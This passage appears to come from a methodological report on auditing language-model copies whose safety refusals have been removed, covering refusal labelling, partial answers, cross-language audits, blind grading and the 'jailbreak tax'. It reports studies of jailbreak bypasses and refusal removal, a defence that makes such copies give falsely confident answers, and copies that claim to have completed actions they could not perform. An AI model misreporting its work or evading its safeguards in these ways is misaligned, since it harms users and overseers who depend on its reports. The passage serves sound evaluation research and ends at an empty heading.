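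Human annotators sometimes disagree about how to label a reply. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, pairs of annotators gave the same label to between 82% and 90% of replies, and the three annotators had split two to one on each of the panel's five errors. But in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, two annotators agreed on every reply about whether the model had complied. Having at least two people label the same replies and settle the disputed ones together shows how precise the human standard is. *Measuring What Matters* also points to the Alternative Annotator Test, a statistical test for deciding whether a language model's labels can replace human ones.

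### Replies that break off or turn to nonsense

The audit should give the copy the same token limit as the hazardous test. Young stopped every reply at 512 tokens, and 65.8% of the copies' non-refusing replies reached that limit. This probably affected the refusal counts less than that figure suggests, since most refusals come early. When Young had WildGuard judge only the first 256 tokens, the copies' average refusal rate rose by 0.6 percentage points, and the largest significant change for any one model was 5.1 points. But this comparison can't detect refusals that would have come after 512 tokens. A copy that explains the background at length and then declines at the crucial step would count as compliant if it reached the limit before declining.

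Empty and garbled replies need their own category. They lower the hazardous score because the model is damaged, so counting them as refusals would mislead the evaluator about why the score fell. The software that selected Young's copies counts an empty reply as a refusal, but Young's own audit counted empty and garbled replies separately. They made up at most 0.6% of the replies from any original or main copy.

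Automatic rules for finding nonsense also make mistakes. One of Young's rules flagged 162 replies for long runs of a repeated character. On a second check, 119 of them turned out to be false alarms, mostly because the runs were constants and decorative lines in working code. How well judges handle garbled text is also unclear, since *Refusal-Gated Decoding* removed such replies before testing its panel.

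### Refusals in reasoning mode

A copy that answers readily with reasoning switched off, as in Young's tests, may refuse when it can think first.

Yamaguchi and colleagues studied how written reasoning affects refusals in four original models. For each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, they generated five passages of reasoning and then five final answers from each passage. Answers that followed the same passage mostly agreed on whether to comply, but for some prompts one passage led to compliance and another to refusal. For one prompt, an opening sentence consistently led to compliance over 15 continuations, while another with almost the same meaning consistently led to refusal over 15.

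A greedy reply records only one of these paths, so if a copy refuses a prompt in 20% of its attempts, the reply will show either a refusal or an answer, and repeating it won't reveal the 20%. One reply per prompt, sampled at the randomness setting that the hazardous test will use, gives a fair estimate of the overall refusal rate. Several replies per prompt also show which prompts the copy refuses only sometimes, but they can't replace more prompts. If each prompt is either always refused or always answered, 25 replies to each of 40 prompts give no more information about the overall rate than one reply to each. The confidence interval should treat each prompt as one unit, as with grouped benchmark questions.

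The refusal label should depend on the final answer, because a model may consider refusing while it reasons and then comply. Zabihi and Pelaseyed note that their older keyword rules could match text inside the reasoning, and a match there doesn't establish that the model refused.

### Refusals partway through an agent task

In an agent task, the model works through many steps with tools and can refuse at any of them, so rare refusals add up over a long task. A copy that refuses at 1% of steps, independently each time, will refuse at least once in about 39% of 50-step tasks, while an audit that uses single questions would find a refusal rate of 1%.

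Refusals are also harder to recognise in these tasks because a model can fail in many other ways. Zabihi and Pelaseyed count a refusal only if the model visibly declines all or a necessary part of the authorised task for a reason of safety, policy or misuse. They don't count a warning followed by the requested action, a failed command, a missing file, a lost connection or a run that ends early without a solution.

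They applied this definition to 650 runs of original models, 504 of which had failed. The runs were too long to read in full, so a program extracted the first and last messages and any passages that resembled a refusal, and a language model labelled these excerpts twice. It found no refusals either time. Kappa is undefined here because two labellers who always give the same answer would agree completely by chance.

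The formula for zero counts would put the refusal rate below 0.5%, but only if the detector catches every refusal. If it catches only half, the limit doubles. Zabihi and Pelaseyed did not test what share of refusals their method would catch, and a refusal in unusual words might never have reached the labelling model, so they draw no conclusion about how common refusals were. An evaluator could measure that share by inserting known refusals, some of them indirect, into a few transcripts and counting how many the procedure finds.

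## Checking for hedged answers, and across phrasings and languages

A refusal count treats every reply that isn't a refusal as an answer. Some of those replies leave out most of the requested information and will score poorly on a test of hazardous questions. A model whose refusals have been removed may also answer freely in one phrasing or language but withhold information in another, so a refusal count may not apply to a test that uses different phrasing or a different language.

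### Grading replies on a scale

A five-grade scale separates replies that lose marks from replies that are only wordier than necessary. Suppose the question is "Why does bread dough rise?" and the marking scheme gives one mark for each of four points: yeast feeds on sugars, it releases carbon dioxide, gluten traps the gas, and warmth speeds this up.

| Grade | Example reply | Marks out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
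| Refusal | "I can't help with that." | 0 |
| Deflection | A short history of bread, with advice to ask a baker | 0 |
| Partial answer | "Yeast releases carbon dioxide. I'd rather not go into detail." | 1 |
| Full answer with warnings | All four points, after a paragraph on the risks of eating raw dough | 4 |
| Full answer | All four points | 4 |

Refusals, deflections and partial answers lower the score. Warnings don't, unless they use up the token limit before the answer is complete. The grade therefore has to depend on the reply's content rather than its tone, so a full answer still counts as full if it opens with three paragraphs of caution. A reply that covers only one of four points is partial, even if it sounds cheerful.

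Partial answers also change the formula for the copy's score. Let *r* now include deflections as well as refusals, let *h* be the share of partial answers, and let *k* be the fraction of the marks that partial answers keep. Then

S = (1 − r − h(1 − k))(a − d + t)

Suppose an original model can answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and a copy has the same abilities. If the copy refuses 2% of the questions and gives partial answers worth half marks to another 20%, it scores 0.88 × 60, or about 53. An evaluator who counted only refusals would expect about 59 and would wrongly attribute the 6-point difference to damage.

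### Hedging that a refusal count misses

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) used a similar scale to compare 19 released models on protein-design requests. The 141 prompts form 47 sets of three. The prompts in each set pose the same task, one about a harmless human protein, one about a protein from a serious pathogen, and one about a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism. Every model answered each prompt five times, and judge models graded the replies. The table gives the results for four models on the highest-risk prompts, as rounded percentages of replies.

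| Model | Full answer | Partial answer | Deflection | Refusal | No usable reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 59 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 16 | 64 | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 16 | 2 | 0 | 82 | 0 |

DeepSeek R1 refused slightly less often than Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite but gave far fewer full answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave as few full answers as Grok 4.20, although it refused 6% of the time and Grok refused 82%. Nine of the 18 frontier models in the study refused fewer than half of the highest-risk prompts and gave partial answers to at least 10% of them. A yes-or-no count would record most of those partial answers as compliance.

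Some of this hedging has causes other than safety training. The judges linked only 175 of the nine models' 540 partial answers to a safety concern. Across all the models, partial answers and deflections were more common on the harmless prompts (18.0%) than on the riskiest ones (13.5%), partly because some models refused the riskiest prompts outright instead of hedging. The scale also has no grade for a full answer with warnings, so the judges may have graded some complete answers as partial.

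For 2% of the replies, each of the three judges gave a different grade. Weidener and colleagues conclude that these disputes were only about the type of refusal, since nearly all of the replies ended up graded as refusals or unusable. That doesn't follow, because their rule settles a three-way split by taking the most restrictive grade. Only two of the five grades count as answering, so the final grade after a three-way split can never be one of them, even if two judges thought the model had answered. The effect on the results is small, but an evaluator who uses several judges should publish their votes as well as the final grade.

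### Warnings and omissions after refusals are gone

Removing a model's refusals does not necessarily remove its disclaimers, the remarks it adds about sensitive content. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) studied translation and summarising for the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, whose rulings can describe violent and sexual crimes in detail. They gave 100 of the most severe passages to Llama 3.3 70B and to a copy with its refusals removed. Refusals fell from 6.8% to zero, but disclaimers fell only from 7.9% to 5.1%. The disclaimers are a nuisance to a court clerk, but most of them would not lower a model's score on a test of hazardous capabilities.

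Omissions would lower a model's score, and judges are much worse at spotting them than at spotting refusals or disclaimers. One judge found softened or missing details in 12.3% of the original model's summaries and 3.7% of those from the copy with refusals removed. However, when Wuhrmann and colleagues compared three judges on the original model's replies, agreement (kappa) was about 0.98 for refusals and 0.75–0.80 for disclaimers, but only 0.40 for softened summaries and 0.05 for softened translations. A summary has to leave something out, so the judges had to guess which omissions were deliberate.

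People also have difficulty identifying evasion. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) had two people label 128 replies to politically sensitive questions. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 1.0 for refusals but 0.40 for evasion. On a separate set of 96 replies from modified models, a judge model labelled 43 as evasive, and a human agreed on only 14 of those. An evaluator who relied on that judge would think the modified models hedged much more than they did.

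It is probably better to ask the judge which points of a full answer each reply contains than to ask whether the reply is evasive. The evaluator can list those points before collecting any replies. Translations and summaries suit this approach because the source text contains the answer. These tasks also let an evaluator test a copy on disturbing material that contains no dangerous information.

Models trained to comply can also hold back. Khursheed and colleagues found occasional refusals in the helpful-only Opus 4.5, in addition to the leftover ones in the helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 and Jinx, a helpful-only version of a Qwen model, also tended to express regret when the user asked about a harmful answer the model had just given. That regret could turn into a refusal later in a long session, which an audit of single questions would miss.

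### Separating reluctance from ignorance

A model may give a partial answer because it is withholding information or because it lacks the information. Matched sets help distinguish these cases because they vary the risk while keeping the task the same. Here are invented average marks out of 10 for two copies.

| Model | Mild version | Risky version |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.0 | Refuses |
| Copy X | 6.9 | 4.0 |
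| Copy Y | 4.2 | 4.0 |

Both copies do badly on the risky version, so those scores alone can't distinguish them. On the mild version, Copy X does about as well as the original, so it has kept the skill the task needs and is probably holding back on the risky one. Copy Y does badly on the mild version too, which suggests damage.

This reading of Copy X assumes that the two versions are equally hard. Weidener and colleagues checked that prompts at different risk levels had similar lengths and that no technical keywords appeared at only one level. Neither check measures difficulty, and a model that doesn't refuse could still do worse on an obscure pathogen than on a well-studied human protein. In the example set they print, some of the wording and the named software also differ between prompts. An evaluator can choose mild versions about as obscure as the risky ones, then test both on a released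 model that answers them freely. If that model scores about the same on both, they are probably similar in difficulty.

A correct answer to the same question in another form is more direct evidence, because it shows that the model can answer it. GLM-Z1, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 of Frank's politically sensitive questions in English. It refused 3 of 16 such questions in Chinese, but a lack of knowledge can't explain those refusals because it had covered the same topics accurately in English.

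### A crossed audit

A crossed audit gives the copy the same requests under many combinations of conditions. Because the requests stay the same, they can't be the reason for a difference between conditions. An evaluator could vary five things:

- Phrasing can be a plain question, a polite request or a terse instruction.
- Role depends on the system prompt, which can be absent, generic or specific to the evaluator's work. On 36 of the RefusalBench prompts, changing only the system prompt moved three models' refusal rates by 26.7 to 86.7 points.
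- Format can be a single question, a form to fill in or a conversation of several turns.
- Length can be one line, or the same request inside a long document.
- Language can differ between the instruction and the material. When the instruction was in the same language as the sensitive passage, Wuhrmann and colleagues found that the odds of a refusal were about 1.6 times as high for Llama and 2.6 times as high for gpt-oss.

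Three phrasings, three roles, three formats, two lengths and four languages make 216 combinations, so testing 100 requests in every combination would take 21,600 replies. A sample of 12 random combinations per request is enough, balanced so that every option appears equally often. This takes 1,200 replies, with 300 in each language and 100 for each pairing of language and format. Every request should also run once under the exact conditions of the hazardous test, since those conditions determine how much reluctance affects the score.

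Wuhrmann and colleagues put each of their 100 passages into four languages and combined every version with each of 13 variants of task and language. They ran the resulting 5,200 prompts three times on each of five models. About two thirds of the prompts that drew a refusal or disclaimer did so in only one or two of the three runs.

The average over all conditions can hide a high refusal rate for one combination of conditions. Llama refused 6.4% of the court translations overall, but 1.9% of those into German and 13.6% of those into French. The type of task can matter even more. In RefusalBench, four Claude models refused 10% of harmless requests about predicting protein structures and 84% of harmless requests about designing enzymes.

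If the hazardous test uses the language or format with the most refusals, the average refusal rate understates how much refusals lower the score. Suppose a copy refuses 3% of requests overall but 25% in the test's format. If it could answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, it will score about 45, while an evaluator relying on the average would expect about 58. High refusal rates in other languages or formats don't affect that score, but they suggest that the removal was incomplete, and they matter to anyone who wants to apply the result there.

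When a sample is split into many cells, the cell with the highest refusal rate will also look worse than it is. Splitting the sample of 1,200 replies by language, format and role gives 36 cells of about 33 replies each. Even if the true refusal rate is 5% in every cell, there is a 57% chance that at least one will show 15% or more.

Frank had this problem when comparing how often models censored questions about China and matched questions about Western countries. With 8 prompts per condition, one model's gap was 88 points, and another's was 50 points in the opposite direction. With 32 prompts, the first gap shrank to 9 points, and the second reversed direction and grew to 74 points. An evaluator should retest the worst cells on new requests and report the second result.

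### What carries over between languages

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that models represent refusal in much the same way across languages. A model whose refusals were removed using English material should therefore comply in other languages too. Khursheed and colleagues trained models to comply using only English examples and found that they also complied with most harmful prompts in Chinese.

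However, a model can comply without answering honestly. Khursheed and colleagues also asked models about subjects sensitive for the Chinese government. They counted a reply as censored if the model refused or adopted the government's position. The table compares a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model with a copy whose refusals were removed.

| Model and mode | Censored replies | Refusals | Government-line answers |
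|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with reasoning | 93.5% | 21.0% | 72.5% |
| Copy, with reasoning | 96.5% | 0.0% | 96.5% |
| Original, without reasoning | 99.5% | 20.0% | 79.5% |
| Copy, without reasoning | 91.5% | 0.0% | 91.5% |

This copy stopped refusing, but in place of the refusals it mostly gave answers that followed the government's line. An audit that counted only refusals would have given it a perfect score. The helpful-only Claude Opus 4.5 gave no censored replies to the same questions, so they can be answered without a slant.

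Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, found the same pattern in a different Qwen model. The original model refused in 23 of 27 replies about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, and the copy with refusals removed never refused. But the copy agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, with a probability of at least 77% whether the statement was in English, simplified Chinese or traditional Chinese.

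The script had a large effect. Taiwan uses Traditional characters and mainland China uses Simplified ones, and Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, converted statements from one to the other without changing their content. NVIDIA's Bolt model had a 6% probability of agreeing that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic when the statement was in Traditional characters, and 91% when it was in Simplified. Removing the model's refusals hardly changed its overall position in either script. The gap almost vanished for statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea, so Bolt isn't simply worse at reading Simplified Chinese. An audit should therefore treat the two scripts as separate languages. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), an earlier study of the same subject, used only Traditional characters and lists this as a limitation.

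Ko found two other behaviors that a refusal count would miss. After the edit, Bolt said "yes" more often to statements on both sides of the dispute. In Traditional Chinese, the probability of "yes" rose from 22% to 51% for "Taiwan is a country" and from 42% to 60% for one phrasing of the opposite claim. If a test of hazardous knowledge includes yes-or-no questions, each one needs a counterpart whose correct answer is "no", or a model could score well just by tending to agree. The original and the edited copy also both tended to deflect a question in Chinese about Taiwanese independence, replying only with a sentence that named NVIDIA's researchers as their makers.

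Both studies looked for slanted answers only on political subjects. But a developer could train a model to answer dangerous questions vaguely instead of refusing, and removing the refusals might not change this. The modified copy would then seem fully compliant but score low, so the evaluator might conclude that the original model lacked the knowledge.

### Translation errors and weaker judges

A difference between languages can also come from the translation. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report that government AI institutes jointly tested two models in ten languages. They found that literal translations were not good enough and that prompts are hard to make equivalent even when people adapt them to each culture.

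Most mainstream models refuse to translate some harmful material, so Wuhrmann and colleagues used a model with weak safeguards and checked a sample by hand. Wang and colleagues translated their prompts back into English and compared them with the originals. This catches many errors, but the back-translation can match the original even if the foreign version sounds odd or too mild. Keeping the sensitive text fixed and changing only the language of the instruction largely avoids these problems.

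Each language also needs its own baseline from the original model. The original Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of Wang and colleagues' harmful prompts in English and 82.9% in Yoruba, so a low refusal rate in Yoruba would be weak evidence that an edit had worked. A model that complies may still give an unusable answer. Vij and colleagues saw more gibberish and invented content in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili.

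Refusals and hedges also vary by language. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models in the joint exercise avoided direct rejections, so a keyword list translated from English would probably miss their refusals. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, they sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions. Vij and colleagues conclude that people still need to check a judge model's labels, especially for these mixed replies.

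A refusal detector that works less well in one language can show a false difference in refusal rates between languages. *AfriGuard* (2026) measured refusals in ten African languages with a baseline detector and a purpose-built one. The purpose-built detector found more refusals in the same models' replies, possibly because it could process longer texts without cutting them off.

Researchers often don't measure how reliable a judge model is in the language they test. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes studies that justify their judge with results from English instead. Choosing a judge that knows the language well isn't enough to ensure reliability. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), the model that ranked best on a Korean knowledge test was the worst at judging safety in Korean.

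An evaluator can measure the judge's error separately by translating labelled replies and checking whether the judge's verdict changes. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, using six judges and five translations of each English reply. On prompts about violence and crime, each judge was highly consistent across languages about whether a reply was a refusal, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.86 to 0.99. Agreement about whether a reply was safe was lower, at 0.37 to 0.80. Some of the inconsistency may come from the machine translation.

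On prompts asking for advice, two of the judges gave the same refusal label across languages 99.9% of the time, but their agreement after correcting for chance was zero because almost none of the replies were refusals. The same can happen when a model's refusals have been successfully removed. The test set for the judge therefore needs plenty of known refusals and partial answers in every language, and native speakers should check the labels.

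## Checking answer quality, judgement and effort

Audits for refusals and hedges show whether a copy tries to answer, but not whether it answers well. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) made three copies each of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and all six scored close to the maximum for harmful compliance. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the original Llama scored 51.8% and its copies scored 52.2%, 48.6% and 32.5%. The last copy had lost more than a third of the original's accuracy, which could not be seen from its compliance score.

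Benchmarks would detect a loss that large, but they are less likely to pick up errors in long written answers or changes in how the copy weighs evidence and how much effort it puts in.

### Grading answers blind

A blinded spot check uses questions that need written answers and that both models will answer. The evaluator takes one reply per question from each model, removes the model's name, shuffles the replies and gives them to graders. The graders mark each reply against a key that someone wrote before seeing any replies. If no key exists, subject experts have to judge the replies.

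Shuffling doesn't always hide which model wrote a reply. Copies may add fewer warnings than their originals, and graders can learn to recognise this. An easy test is to ask the graders, after marking, to guess which model wrote each reply. If they are right much more than half the time, their expectations may have influenced the marks.

*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes replies that would work from replies that just aren't refusals. To work, an answer has to be relevant, factually correct, in the right order where order matters, and complete enough to use. The same four conditions suit harmless questions. For example, a bread recipe that lists the right ingredients but has the reader bake the dough before it rises is relevant and complete, but its steps are in the wrong order.

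The evaluator also has to decide how to combine the marks. If an answer gets six of seven points right, averaging gives it 86%, even if the error on the seventh ruins the procedure. Marking by the weakest point would give it zero. The spot check should use the same rule as the hazardous test, because a copy that makes one serious error per answer will score well under averaging and very badly under weakest-point marking.

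Grading against a single reference answer can be too strict. In *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026), a judge model compared replies with one reference procedure, and an audit found that about 40% of the points it had marked as missing came from coherent answers that took a different route. The rate was similar for all the models, so this affected the absolute scores more than the comparison between models.

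### Choosing the graders

Language models can grade far more replies than experts can, but many are biased against harmful answers. *Building Helpful-Only Large Language Models* (Ko, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called HELP to measure this bias. It has 196 pairs of replies in which human annotators rated the harmful reply as more helpful than the harmless one. The model under test has to pick the more helpful reply, so random guessing would score 50%.

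GPT-4o scored 19.4%, so it usually preferred the safer and less helpful reply. A judge like that could give a copy's hedged answers better marks than its full ones. Ko and colleagues' helpful-only model scored 69.9%, and an ordinary model trained from the same starting point scored 30.1%. Across seven versions of that model, those that refused more scored lower on HELP (correlation −0.93), but seven closely related versions are not much evidence about other judges.

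An evaluator can run HELP on a judge before trusting it with hazardous replies. A good score isn't enough to justify that trust, because HELP tests whether the judge recognises a helpful answer, not whether the answer is true. Asking the judge whether a reply contains a specific correct fact leaves less room for bias than asking which reply is better.

As with refusal labels, at least two people should grade some of the same replies, and the evaluator should report their kappa separately for correctness and completeness. The judge model should also grade some replies twice, because Russinovich's judge changed its verdict on 10.6% of borderline cases when given identical input again.

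### How many answers to grade

Because both models answer the same questions, the evaluator can work with the difference in marks on each question. Let *s* be the standard deviation of those differences and *d* the true average drop, both on a scale of 0 to 100. For an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% level, the evaluator needs about

n = 7.85 × s² / d²

questions. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)². It is smaller than the 8.56 in the formula for parity because detecting a real drop is a different task from showing that there is none.

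| True drop (points) | Questions if s = 25 | Questions if s = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 | 32 |
| 10 | 50 | 130 |
| 5 | 200 | 500 |
| 3 | 550 | 1,400 |

The right-hand column applies to right-or-wrong marking when about 16% of answers flip. Partial-credit marking usually gives a smaller *s*, and a pilot of about 30 questions will give a rough estimate of *s*.

Expert time soon limits how many replies can be marked. If two graders each mark two models' replies to 200 questions, they have 800 marks to give, which takes 133 hours at ten minutes each. An expert spot check is therefore a realistic way to find a drop of 10 points, but finding a drop of 3 would take much more expert time. For smaller drops, a judge model can mark every reply while experts mark a random sample to measure the judge's errors.

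Those errors make a drop look smaller than it is. If a grader passes a share *a* of the bad answers and fails a share *b* of the good ones, then under right-or-wrong marking

observed drop = true drop × (1 − a − b)

If both error rates are 10%, a true 10-point drop appears as an 8-point drop, and detecting it takes at least 1.6 times as many questions.

### Measuring ability behind a refusal

Blind grading can compare the two models only on questions that the original answers. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to study refused questions without any hazardous content. In the experiment mentioned earlier, they made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, either by instruction or by further training, and then bypassed the refusal. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the original accuracy that is missing at the end:

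tax = (baseline accuracy − accuracy after) / baseline accuracy

The accuracy after the bypass covers only the questions that the model answered, so remaining refusals don't count as lost ability. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right before the bypass. After the bypass, it answers only 80 and gets 60 of them right, which is 75%. The tax is (90 − 75) / 90, or 17%.

This can understate the loss if the questions the model still refuses are mostly the harder ones. If it originally got 76 of those same 80 questions right, its baseline on them was 95%, and the loss is (95 − 75) / 95, or 21%. Calculating both accuracies on the same questions avoids this.

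Nikolić and colleagues also checked whether the model lost the ability when it learned to refuse or only when they bypassed the refusal. Nearly all the accuracy came back when they directly reversed the refusal they had added, so making the model refuse had not destroyed the ability. Accuracy on unrelated subjects also hardly changed. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 83.6% on social science and humanities questions before it learned to refuse mathematics and 84.6% afterwards.

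Nikolić and colleagues also tested a developer's own safety training. They reworded mathematics problems to sound sinister, so that a Claude model refused them without any extra training. They kept only problems that the model could solve when the wording was equally odd but harmless, with unicorns and magic potions. The largest loss in this version of the test was 26%.

Some bypasses reduced accuracy very little and others eliminated most of it, with no clear link to how often they got an answer. Accuracy did not consistently fall more on harder mathematics problems than on easy ones.

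Larger models did no better than smaller ones in that study, which tested Llama models of 8 to 405 billion parameters. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found the opposite with newer models. They tested 28 bypasses on five science benchmarks, mostly in biology. The average loss was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort, partly because weaker models often failed to understand the altered prompts and never got to the question. The two studies also used different bypasses, so the later result doesn't show that the earlier one was wrong about the models it tested.

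The loss also depended on the task. It averaged 21.8% across all the models on GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of reasoning, and 12.0% on a biology test that mostly requires recall. Zhu and colleagues treat this pattern as suggestive because they had only five benchmarks. In a preliminary test on an agent task, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 lost 40% on average, so even a very capable model may lose a lot on long tasks.

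An evaluator can't use any of these percentages to correct the score of a refusal-removed copy, because that copy receives ordinary prompts. The evaluator can still reuse the design by training a model to refuse a harmless subject, removing the refusals in the same way as for the real copy, and using the formula to calculate the loss that the removal causes. Both controls are still necessary, because without them the evaluator could blame the removal for damage from the added refusal training.

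### Telling unwillingness from inability

*Willing but Unable* (Carleo, Liguori and colleagues, 2026) separated willingness from ability on a real task that models often refuse. The researchers asked three sizes of a Qwen coding model to introduce a well-known security flaw into 70 safe Python programs, and ran each program three times. The table gives refusals and successes as percentages of all replies, with the original model's value first and the refusal-removed copy's second.

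| Model size | Programs | Refusals | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 20 longer | 0 / 2 | 32 / 25 |
| 3 billion | 50 shorter | 7 / 0 | 50 / 48 |
| 7 billion | 20 longer | 73 / 0 | 22 / 90 |
| 7 billion | 50 shorter | 5 / 0 | 94 / 89 |
| 14 billion | 20 longer | 100 / 0 | 0 / 88 |
| 14 billion | 50 shorter | 100 / 0 | 0 / 97 |

The largest original model never succeeded because it always refused, but its copy shows that it had the ability. The smallest original rarely refused, so removing its refusals could not help much, and its copy still failed at least half the time. Some of the failed replies changed the wrong part of the program, which suggests inability. Others returned the safe program unchanged except for an added comment. Carleo and colleagues count these replies as inability too, although a reluctant model might do the same.

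The middle model allows a more direct check because the original answered some requests. On the longer programs, the original succeeded in 13 of the 16 replies in which it didn't refuse (81%), and the edited copy succeeded in 90% of all its replies. Carleo and colleagues conclude that the edit revealed an existing ability without altering it. Sixteen replies are too few to establish this, since the 95% interval around 81% runs from about 57% to 93%. The programs the original agreed to change may also have been the easier ones.

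The shorter programs give a better comparison because the original refused only 7 of 150 requests, and the result is less favourable to the copy. The original succeeded in 141 of the other 143 (99%), while the copy succeeded in 134 of 150 (89%). With only 50 different programs, some of this gap may be chance, but it suggests a small loss of ability. Carleo and colleagues also cite the copies' KL divergences, between 1.4 and 1.6, as a sign of preserved ability. Those values are more than ten times Young's limit of 0.1, though the two studies may not have measured the same thing.

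Three automatic tools checked the copies' replies for the flaw, and two of the paper's authors then inspected the 473 replies that at least one tool had flagged. They agreed on about 90% at first and settled the rest by discussion. The published counts imply that they confirmed all 473. Nobody read the replies that no tool had flagged, so any successes among them counted as failures. Mixing in some unflagged replies, without telling the graders which were which, would have tested both the tools and the graders.

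### When a copy gives false answers by design

A copy can also answer wrongly because the original model's developer trained it to. Russinovich, of Microsoft, describes an experimental defence for open-weight models. The released model behaves normally and refuses hazardous requests. If someone removes its refusals, the copy answers fluently but often gets a critical detail wrong.

Russinovich tested the defence on eight models, and it met its targets on seven. In copies of those seven with the defence, between 51% and 90% of answers had a fatal flaw, meaning that the procedure would fail as written and a layperson would not know why. In copies without it, the rate was between 2% and 45%, so even without any deception, nearly half of one copy's answers were unusable.

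Most of the usual checks miss the false answers:

- A compliance classifier counts nearly all of them as successful answers.
- An automatic quality grader from the StrongREJECT benchmark gave similar scores to copies with and without the defence. The two were within 0.18 of each other, on a scale of 0 to 1, in 14 of 16 comparisons. For one model, the false answers even scored higher.
- A marking scheme that checks whether required content is present misses them too. Russinovich deliberately falsified 24 high-scoring answers, and none of them lost any credit.
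- Multiple-choice scores on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy did not fall, because the defence leaves the model's knowledge in place.
- On harmless questions about laboratory protocols, the defence lowered the copies' share of correct answers by only about 3 points on average.

These checks measure willingness, style, coverage or general knowledge, and a falsified answer can match a true one on all of them. To tell the two apart, the grader has to check particular quantities or steps against a reliable source.

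Asking the copy the same question repeatedly and trusting the answers that recur is not a reliable check. On one model, Russinovich tried accepting only the procedures whose details recurred clearly across many replies, but 10 of the 15 accepted still contained a false critical detail. The method did better on some other models, but an evaluator wouldn't know in advance whether it would work on theirs.

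If a test of hazardous knowledge scores correctness, a copy like this will score low, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that the original lacks the knowledge. One warning sign is that the copy does well on multiple-choice questions about a subject but makes specific, confident errors when it writes about it. Ordinary damage could also produce this pattern, so the evaluator should ask the developer whether the model has had such training.

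Automatic correctness grading also needs human checks. Russinovich's automatic pipeline passed two sets of reference answers for one large model. To pass, at least half of the reconstructed procedures in a set had to be fully usable, but human graders found that only 29% and 38% were fully usable.

### Shifts in judgement

In Fafuła's study of share predictions, the copies judged the same evidence differently from their originals. The study collected 21,600 decisions on 60 shares over 18 weeks, with each of four models making five decisions per share per week. The originals never refused this task, so the differences can't come from opinions that the originals had declined to give.

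| Change from original to copy | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that a share would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence (0 to 1) | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words of self-criticism | −0.95 | −2.17 |

Both copies were more optimistic, and the 95% intervals (8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma, 5.0 to 9.7 for Qwen) exclude zero. Fafuła had predicted this shift before collecting the data. Confidence rose in one copy and fell in the other, so an evaluator can't assume that removing refusals makes a model more confident.

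The copies still followed instructions well. Every reply was in the required format, although the Gemma copy named a concrete price or level that would change its answer only 85% of the time, compared with 95% for the original. No model could predict the market, so the optimism reflected a change in inclination, not skill. The models did only one task, in Polish, and Fafuła acknowledges that the effect may be a general tendency towards positive answers.

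A shift like this would hardly affect a multiple-choice virology test, but it could matter when the model has to assess whether its own work has succeeded. An optimistic agent may stop early because it treats the task as finished. It may also score higher by persisting with a difficult approach that a less optimistic one would abandon.

Agreeing too readily with users is another change in judgement. Four of the five models that Khursheed and colleagues examined, including the helpful-only Claude Opus 4.5, endorsed users' delusions. When the researchers tried to train this behaviour out of their own helpful-only models, they often failed. A model that agrees too readily could lose marks on a test that includes misleading material or a conversation partner who suggests a wrong answer.

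*H-Neurons* (2025) uses several tests that an evaluator could run on both models. One measures how often the model answers a question without correcting its false premise. Another measures how often the model adopts the false version when given a text that contradicts well-known facts. A third tests whether the model gives in to a sceptical user.

Some of Kabir and Tiganj's copies also claimed to have completed actions they couldn't perform, or invented facts about things that don't exist. Further training greatly reduced these false claims without restoring refusals or lowering general ability, so the problem seems to be separate from both. These claims matter most in agent tasks, where marking based on the model's own report would reward an invented success. Marking should check the actual result, such as whether the program runs.

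Removing refusals can also make a model guess more. Ko and colleagues gave their two models SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions in which unattempted questions are counted separately. The ordinary model left 20.0% unanswered and the helpful-only model 2.4%. Their accuracy on the questions they attempted was almost the same (4.6% and 4.8%), but the share of all questions answered correctly rose from 3.7% to 4.6%, and the share answered wrongly from 76% to 93%. The helpful-only model would therefore score slightly higher on a test that ignores wrong answers and much lower on one that deducts marks for them, though neither difference would reflect a real change in knowledge.

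### Shifts in effort

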